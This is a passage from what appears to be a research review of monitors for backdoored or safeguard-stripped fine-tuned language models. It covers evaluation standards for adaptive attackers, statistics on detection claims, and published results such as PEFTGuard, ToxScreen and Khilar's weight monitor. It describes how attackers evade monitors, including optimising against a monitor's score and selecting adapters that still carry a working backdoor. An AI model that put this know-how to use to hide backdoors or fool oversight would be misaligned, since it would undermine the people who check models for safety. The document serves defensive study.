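The undetectability theorems don't apply to a general loss of safeguards, because they require the altered answers to be vanishingly rare. A model that has stopped refusing gives harmful answers to ordinary dangerous requests. Given ten such requests, the Llama model that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 ordinary examples would give seven or eight harmful answers on average, while the original model would give fewer than one. An inspector can choose to send dangerous requests even if they are rare in normal traffic.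 The white-box theorems don't apply either, because an inspector who has the weights can also run the model.

A provider that tests its customers' models can therefore find this kind of damage without a weight check or a probe. Weight checks and probes are most useful when the loss of safeguards depends on a trigger or a code that testers don't know. The theorems are also most discouraging for defenders in this situation.

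The theorems also assume more control than many attackers have. In most of them, the trainer writes the weights directly or chooses the random numbers used in training. A customer of a hosted service can do neither. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a client could guard against their white-box backdoors by supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the trainer followed the algorithm. A provider that runs the training itself already has equivalent protection. They also think that a backdoor planted through training data alone would probably not be white-box undetectable, because existing defences look for its statistical traces. They base this judgement on experiments rather than a proof, and it leaves open what a customer could achieve with carefully chosen data.

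A publisher of open weights has the necessary control, but each white-box theorem compares the backdoored model with an unusual kind of clean model: a simple model built on random features, an obfuscated network, a copy with added noise, or a network with a frozen random first layer. None of them covers an ordinary fine-tuned language model, which would need to be compared with the models that normal fine-tuning produces. An undetectable change to such a model may be possible, but these theorems don't prove it.

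Defenders can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to inputs can work, but only if the defender knows roughly how large a change activates the backdoor. They also prove that some backdoors survive further training. Choudhary and colleagues found that 20 passes of further training on clean images cut their backdoor's success rate from 80% to 3% in one classifier, but in two others it stayed above 99%. Without the trigger, a provider would find it hard to check whether further training had worked.

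The game that Christiano and colleagues studied differs from fine-tuning in two ways, one that makes the real defender's task harder and one that makes it easier. Real attackers choose their own triggers, so the game's guarantees for defenders don't carry over. But the defender in the game doesn't have the honest function f, while a fine-tuning provider still has the original model. A defender who had f could win every time by comparing the two functions' answers on each input.

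A provider can't flag every difference, because customers pay for fine-tuning to change the model's answers. It could instead flag conversations in which the new model complies and the original would have refused. The provider would have to run both models, and it would miss requests in a code that the original doesn't understand. But for dangerous requests in plain language, this would work even if the trigger had left no detectable trace in the weights, as long as the original still refused when the trigger was added to the request.

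## Do published tests measure resistance to an adaptive attacker?

The theorems don't show how well any existing monitor would perform against a real attacker. Only tests can show that, but most published tests of fine-tuning monitors use models that nobody was trying to hide. A few recent studies include attempts to evade the monitor, with mixed results.

### What a sound test requires

Researchers who work on adversarial images developed the rules for testing against adaptive attackers after years of seeing defences fail soon after publication. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, start with the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, a claim that a defence works is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For a fine-tuning monitor, the threat model should at least specify whether the attacker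 is a customer who supplies data or a publisher who controls the whole procedure. Merrill and Medley (2026), in *Symmetry Defeats Auditing*, got malicious fine-tunes past one auditing tool and complain that many others "do not specify the attacker-defender relationship".

The attacker should know everything about the defence except, perhaps, a small secret. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. The key in activation watermarking meets the first condition, though replacing it takes hours of retraining. Aremu and colleagues did not test whether attackers can extract the key through queries.

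The attacks must also be designed for the defence under test. Carlini and colleagues call tests with non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility" and see no justification for assuming that an attacker doesn't know the defence exists.

A test can include an adaptive attack and still overstate a defence's resistance. Designers tested almost no new image defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But Tramèr and colleagues found that designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. The attacks that worked were simpler than the designers' attacks and needed only well-known tools. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined, so they conclude that nobody can automate the work of adapting attacks to defences. This limits what any fixed collection of attacked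 models can show about a new monitor.

Some simple checks can reveal a weak attack. Attackers with more time or more freedom should do better, and an adaptive attack should beat every non-adaptive one. The test of activation watermarking fails the last check, because practising on a copy made the attack less successful.

Carlini and colleagues ask for a full curve of detection rate against false-positive rate when a defence rejects some inputs. Testers should at least fix the false-positive rate before the attack begins, as Aremu and colleagues did.

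Carlini and colleagues also want designers to release their code and trained models. When Athalye and colleagues tested image defences in 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding some defences as evaluating them.

### Is the model still dangerous, and still useful?

An attack on an image classifier succeeds once the altered photograph fools both the classifier and its detector, but tests of fine-tuning attacks must check two more things. A fine-tuned model that passes a weight check is useful to an attacker only if its safeguards are gone, so testers need to send it dangerous requests and look at the answers. They also need to measure how much general ability the model has lost.

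*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) tested adaptive attacks on a neural network that detects backdoored LoRA adapters from their weights. The attackers had a copy of the monitor, trained on the same data with the same settings. The adapters were for Llama-2-7B, and their ordinary task was to classify film reviews. The table shows one of the attacks at increasing strength.

| Strength of attack | Evaded the monitor | Backdoor worked | Accuracy on ordinary reviews |
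|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| Low | 16% | 98.3% | 97.1% |
| Medium | 65% | 79.1% | 97.1% |
| High | 100% | 45.5% | 96.9% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that an attacker must sacrifice a lot to evade detection. The averages may overstate that loss. At the highest strength, the backdoor's success averaged 45.5% with a standard deviation of 48 percentage points, almost the largest possible for percentages with that average. If this is the spread across adapters, as it appears to be, most adapters either kept their backdoor almost intact or lost it almost completely. An attacker could test them all and publish one that still worked.

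Random changes to the weights, by contrast, never got an adapter past the monitor, even when they were large enough to cut ordinary accuracy to 65%. A test that used only random changes would have made the monitor look perfectly robust.

### How little a perfect score proves

Many published samples are too small to support strong claims even about attackers who don't adapt. If a monitor misses a share p of harmful cases, the chance that it catches all of n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a perfect score is

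p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five cases, 0.05^(1/5) is about 0.55, so p is about 45%. A monitor that misses 45% of attacks would catch all five about one time in twenty.

| Harmful cases, all caught | Highest true miss rate compatible with this (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Paul's test sets have two to five adapters per class, so they fall in or between the top two rows. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested each of their classifiers on 50 backdoored and 50 harmless adapters, so any one classifier's true miss rate could be as high as 5.8%.

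The same formula applies to false alarms, where a 5.8% rate would be a serious problem. Public repositories host hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, according to Lelle. At that rate, a monitor would wrongly flag 5,800 of every 100,000 harmless ones. To show that the rate is below 1%, a tester would need to test about 300 harmless adapters and get no false alarms.

The formula also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the monitor will be used on. Adaptive attackers break this assumption because they look for cases the monitor misses. So even if the monitor caught all of 10,000 ordinary backdoors, that result would put no upper limit on how often such an attacker succeeds.

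### Twenty malicious jobs in ten thousand

Evasion would lower the share of a provider's alarms that are real. Suppose customers submit 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 20 are malicious, and the monitor has a 1% false-positive rate. If it catches 95% of the malicious jobs, it raises 19 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so roughly one alarm in six is real. If attackers adapt and 80% of the malicious jobs evade the monitor, it raises 4 correct alarms and still about 100 false ones, so about one in 26 is real.

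The provider might not notice the evasion, because the total falls by only 15 alarms and the number of false alarms typically varies by about 10 between batches of 10,000 jobs. Staff who investigated every alarm would find fewer malicious jobs, but they would also find fewer if attackers had given up. To tell the difference, the provider would have to keep submitting malicious jobs of its own, including some designed to evade the monitor.

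A stricter threshold with a 0.1% false-positive rate would reduce the workload by cutting false alarms to about 10. But confirming a rate that low takes about 3,000 harmless cases without an alarm, far more than Paul, Lelle or Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had.

### When simple tests favour the wrong defence

Non-adaptive tests can also rank defences in the wrong order. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, studied a way of training models to ignore manipulative additions to a prompt. It is a defence, not a monitor, but it works on activations. The original model processes a clean prompt, the model in training processes a manipulated version, and training minimises

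Σ ‖h_new(manipulated) − h_original(clean)‖²

Here h is an activation. The sum runs over every layer and the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, typically about six formatting tokens just before the reply. Output consistency training is a simpler alternative that trains the model to give the manipulated prompt the same reply that the original model gave to the clean one.

Shah and colleagues compared the two methods on five reasoning models, first with fixed collections of attack prompts and then with an attacker model that they trained separately against each defended model. On GPT-OSS-20B, one fixed collection succeeded 4.4% of the time against the output method and 29.6% against the activation method. The adaptive attacker succeeded 57.4% of the time against the output method and 37.0% against the activation method. The two pairs of figures come from different tasks, so their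 sizes aren't directly comparable. Still, a developer who ran only the fixed tests would have chosen the defence that did worse against the adaptive attacker.

On Gemma-4-E4B, both methods reduced the success of the fixed attacks to nearly zero, but neither held up against the adaptive attacker. On Phi-4-reasoning, the output method resisted the adaptive attacker better, but the model lost much of its accuracy on ordinary tasks.

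All these attackers wrote prompts. Shah and colleagues didn't test whether the protection survives an attacker who can fine-tune the model.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) originally reported a similar gap for a response-time probe, which reads activations from the first few tokens of a reply. In the June version, the probe caught every attack of two simpler types on a Llama model, but only 65% of the attacks that Mitra had selected against it. On a Mistral model, it caught none of the selected attacks. In November, Mitra added a note that the empirical results "are not supported" because of errors in the evaluation code. The figures are therefore not evidence for or against the probe.

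The episode shows that the calculations above allow for a small sample but not for faulty code. Mitra had given confidence intervals, including an upper limit of 9% for an attack that failed in all 40 attempts, but they couldn't account for an error in the code. Mitra had at least published the code, which lets other people look for such errors. The study also didn't test the probe on fine-tuned models.

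### What ToxScreen measures

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released about 800 backdoored models, based on six open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The collection is far larger than most of those above and meets several of the requirements. It includes a matching clean model for every configuration, trained without the poisoned examples, so a monitor can't score well just by detecting fine-tuning. The paper also measured whether the backdoors worked and how they affected general performance. Average accuracy on four general tests stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models'.

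It was important to check that the backdoors worked. Hughes and colleagues report the strongest refusal-suppressing backdoor for each of the six models. With the trigger, these models gave harmful answers to between 22% and 82% of dangerous requests. The weakest of these backdoors, in Qwen3-4B, raised the rate of harmful answers only from 13% to 22%. A monitor that passed this model would have missed very little, but a simple count of missed backdoors would include it as a failure.

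The benchmark tests whether a defender can find the trigger. The defender has the suspect model's weights but no trusted original to compare them with, which rules out monitors that need ΔW. The most successful method tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. In one test, ranking first was uninformative because 97% of random tokens had the same effect.

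Hughes and colleagues had added the planted trigger to the list themselves. This makes little difference for a one-token trigger, since a defender could try the whole vocabulary, but nobody could try every possible phrase.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained some models to leave fewer traces. Refusal suppression then worked only about 9% of the time on average, compared with about 39% in matching models without this extra training. Backdoors that made the model's tone hostile still worked about 68% of the time on average in the smaller models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, however, the extra training stopped the backdoors from working and roughly halved general performance.

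These results are some of the best evidence that hiding makes it harder for an attacker to remove refusals. But the experiment measured only this added difficulty, not whether the quieter models were any harder for monitors to detect. Hughes and colleagues also tried only one general approach, and another might hinder the attacker less.

### Weight monitors and fine-tuners who know them

The closest thing to a full test of a weight-geometry monitor against an informed fine-tuner appeared in November 2026. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, built a monitor that tries to name a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. For each token in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly ΔW acts on that token in the early layers. It then compares the result with the same measurement on several clean fine-tunes of the same original model:

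z = (token's score − average score in clean fine-tunes) / standard deviation in clean fine-tunes

The comparison is essential because even unrelated clean fine-tunes produce similar token rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. The monitor outputs the word-like token with the highest z. For a backdoor triggered by "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar set the rule in writing before creating the test backdoors. The monitor identified part of the trigger in 14 out of 14 ordinary cases and in most cases where an attacker had tried some simpler ways of hiding. It failed on all eight models when the attacker optimised against the monitor's score. The backdoors still worked every time, and ordinary accuracy did not change.

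Eight models are enough to show that this monitor is not robust, because that takes only one working attack. Showing that a monitor is robust would take more than eight. The result is also evidence that hiding a trace doesn't have to weaken the backdoor. Hiding clearly weakened it in the experiments by Hughes and colleagues and, at least on average, in those by Sun and colleagues, but not in Khilar's. How much hiding weakens a backdoor seems to depend on the monitor, the hidden behaviour and the attacker's skill.

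In all eight models, the trigger's token still ranked first in some part of the weights that the monitor examined, but another token scored higher in another part. Because the attack left this trace of the trigger, a better rule for combining the scores might recover it, at least until an attacker optimised against that rule.

Khilar's main models had fewer than half a billion parameters, and their task was artificial. The backdoor made them agree with a user's wrong answer to a simple factual question. Naming the trigger is also harder than flagging a model as suspicious, so a monitor that only had to flag the model might have done better.

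No one appears to have published a test of a weight-geometry monitor against an attacker who knows how the monitor works and fine-tunes a model to stop refusing altogether. Khilar's attackers also had as much control over training as a model's publisher, so their success is only weak evidence that a customer who can choose only the data and a few settings would succeed.
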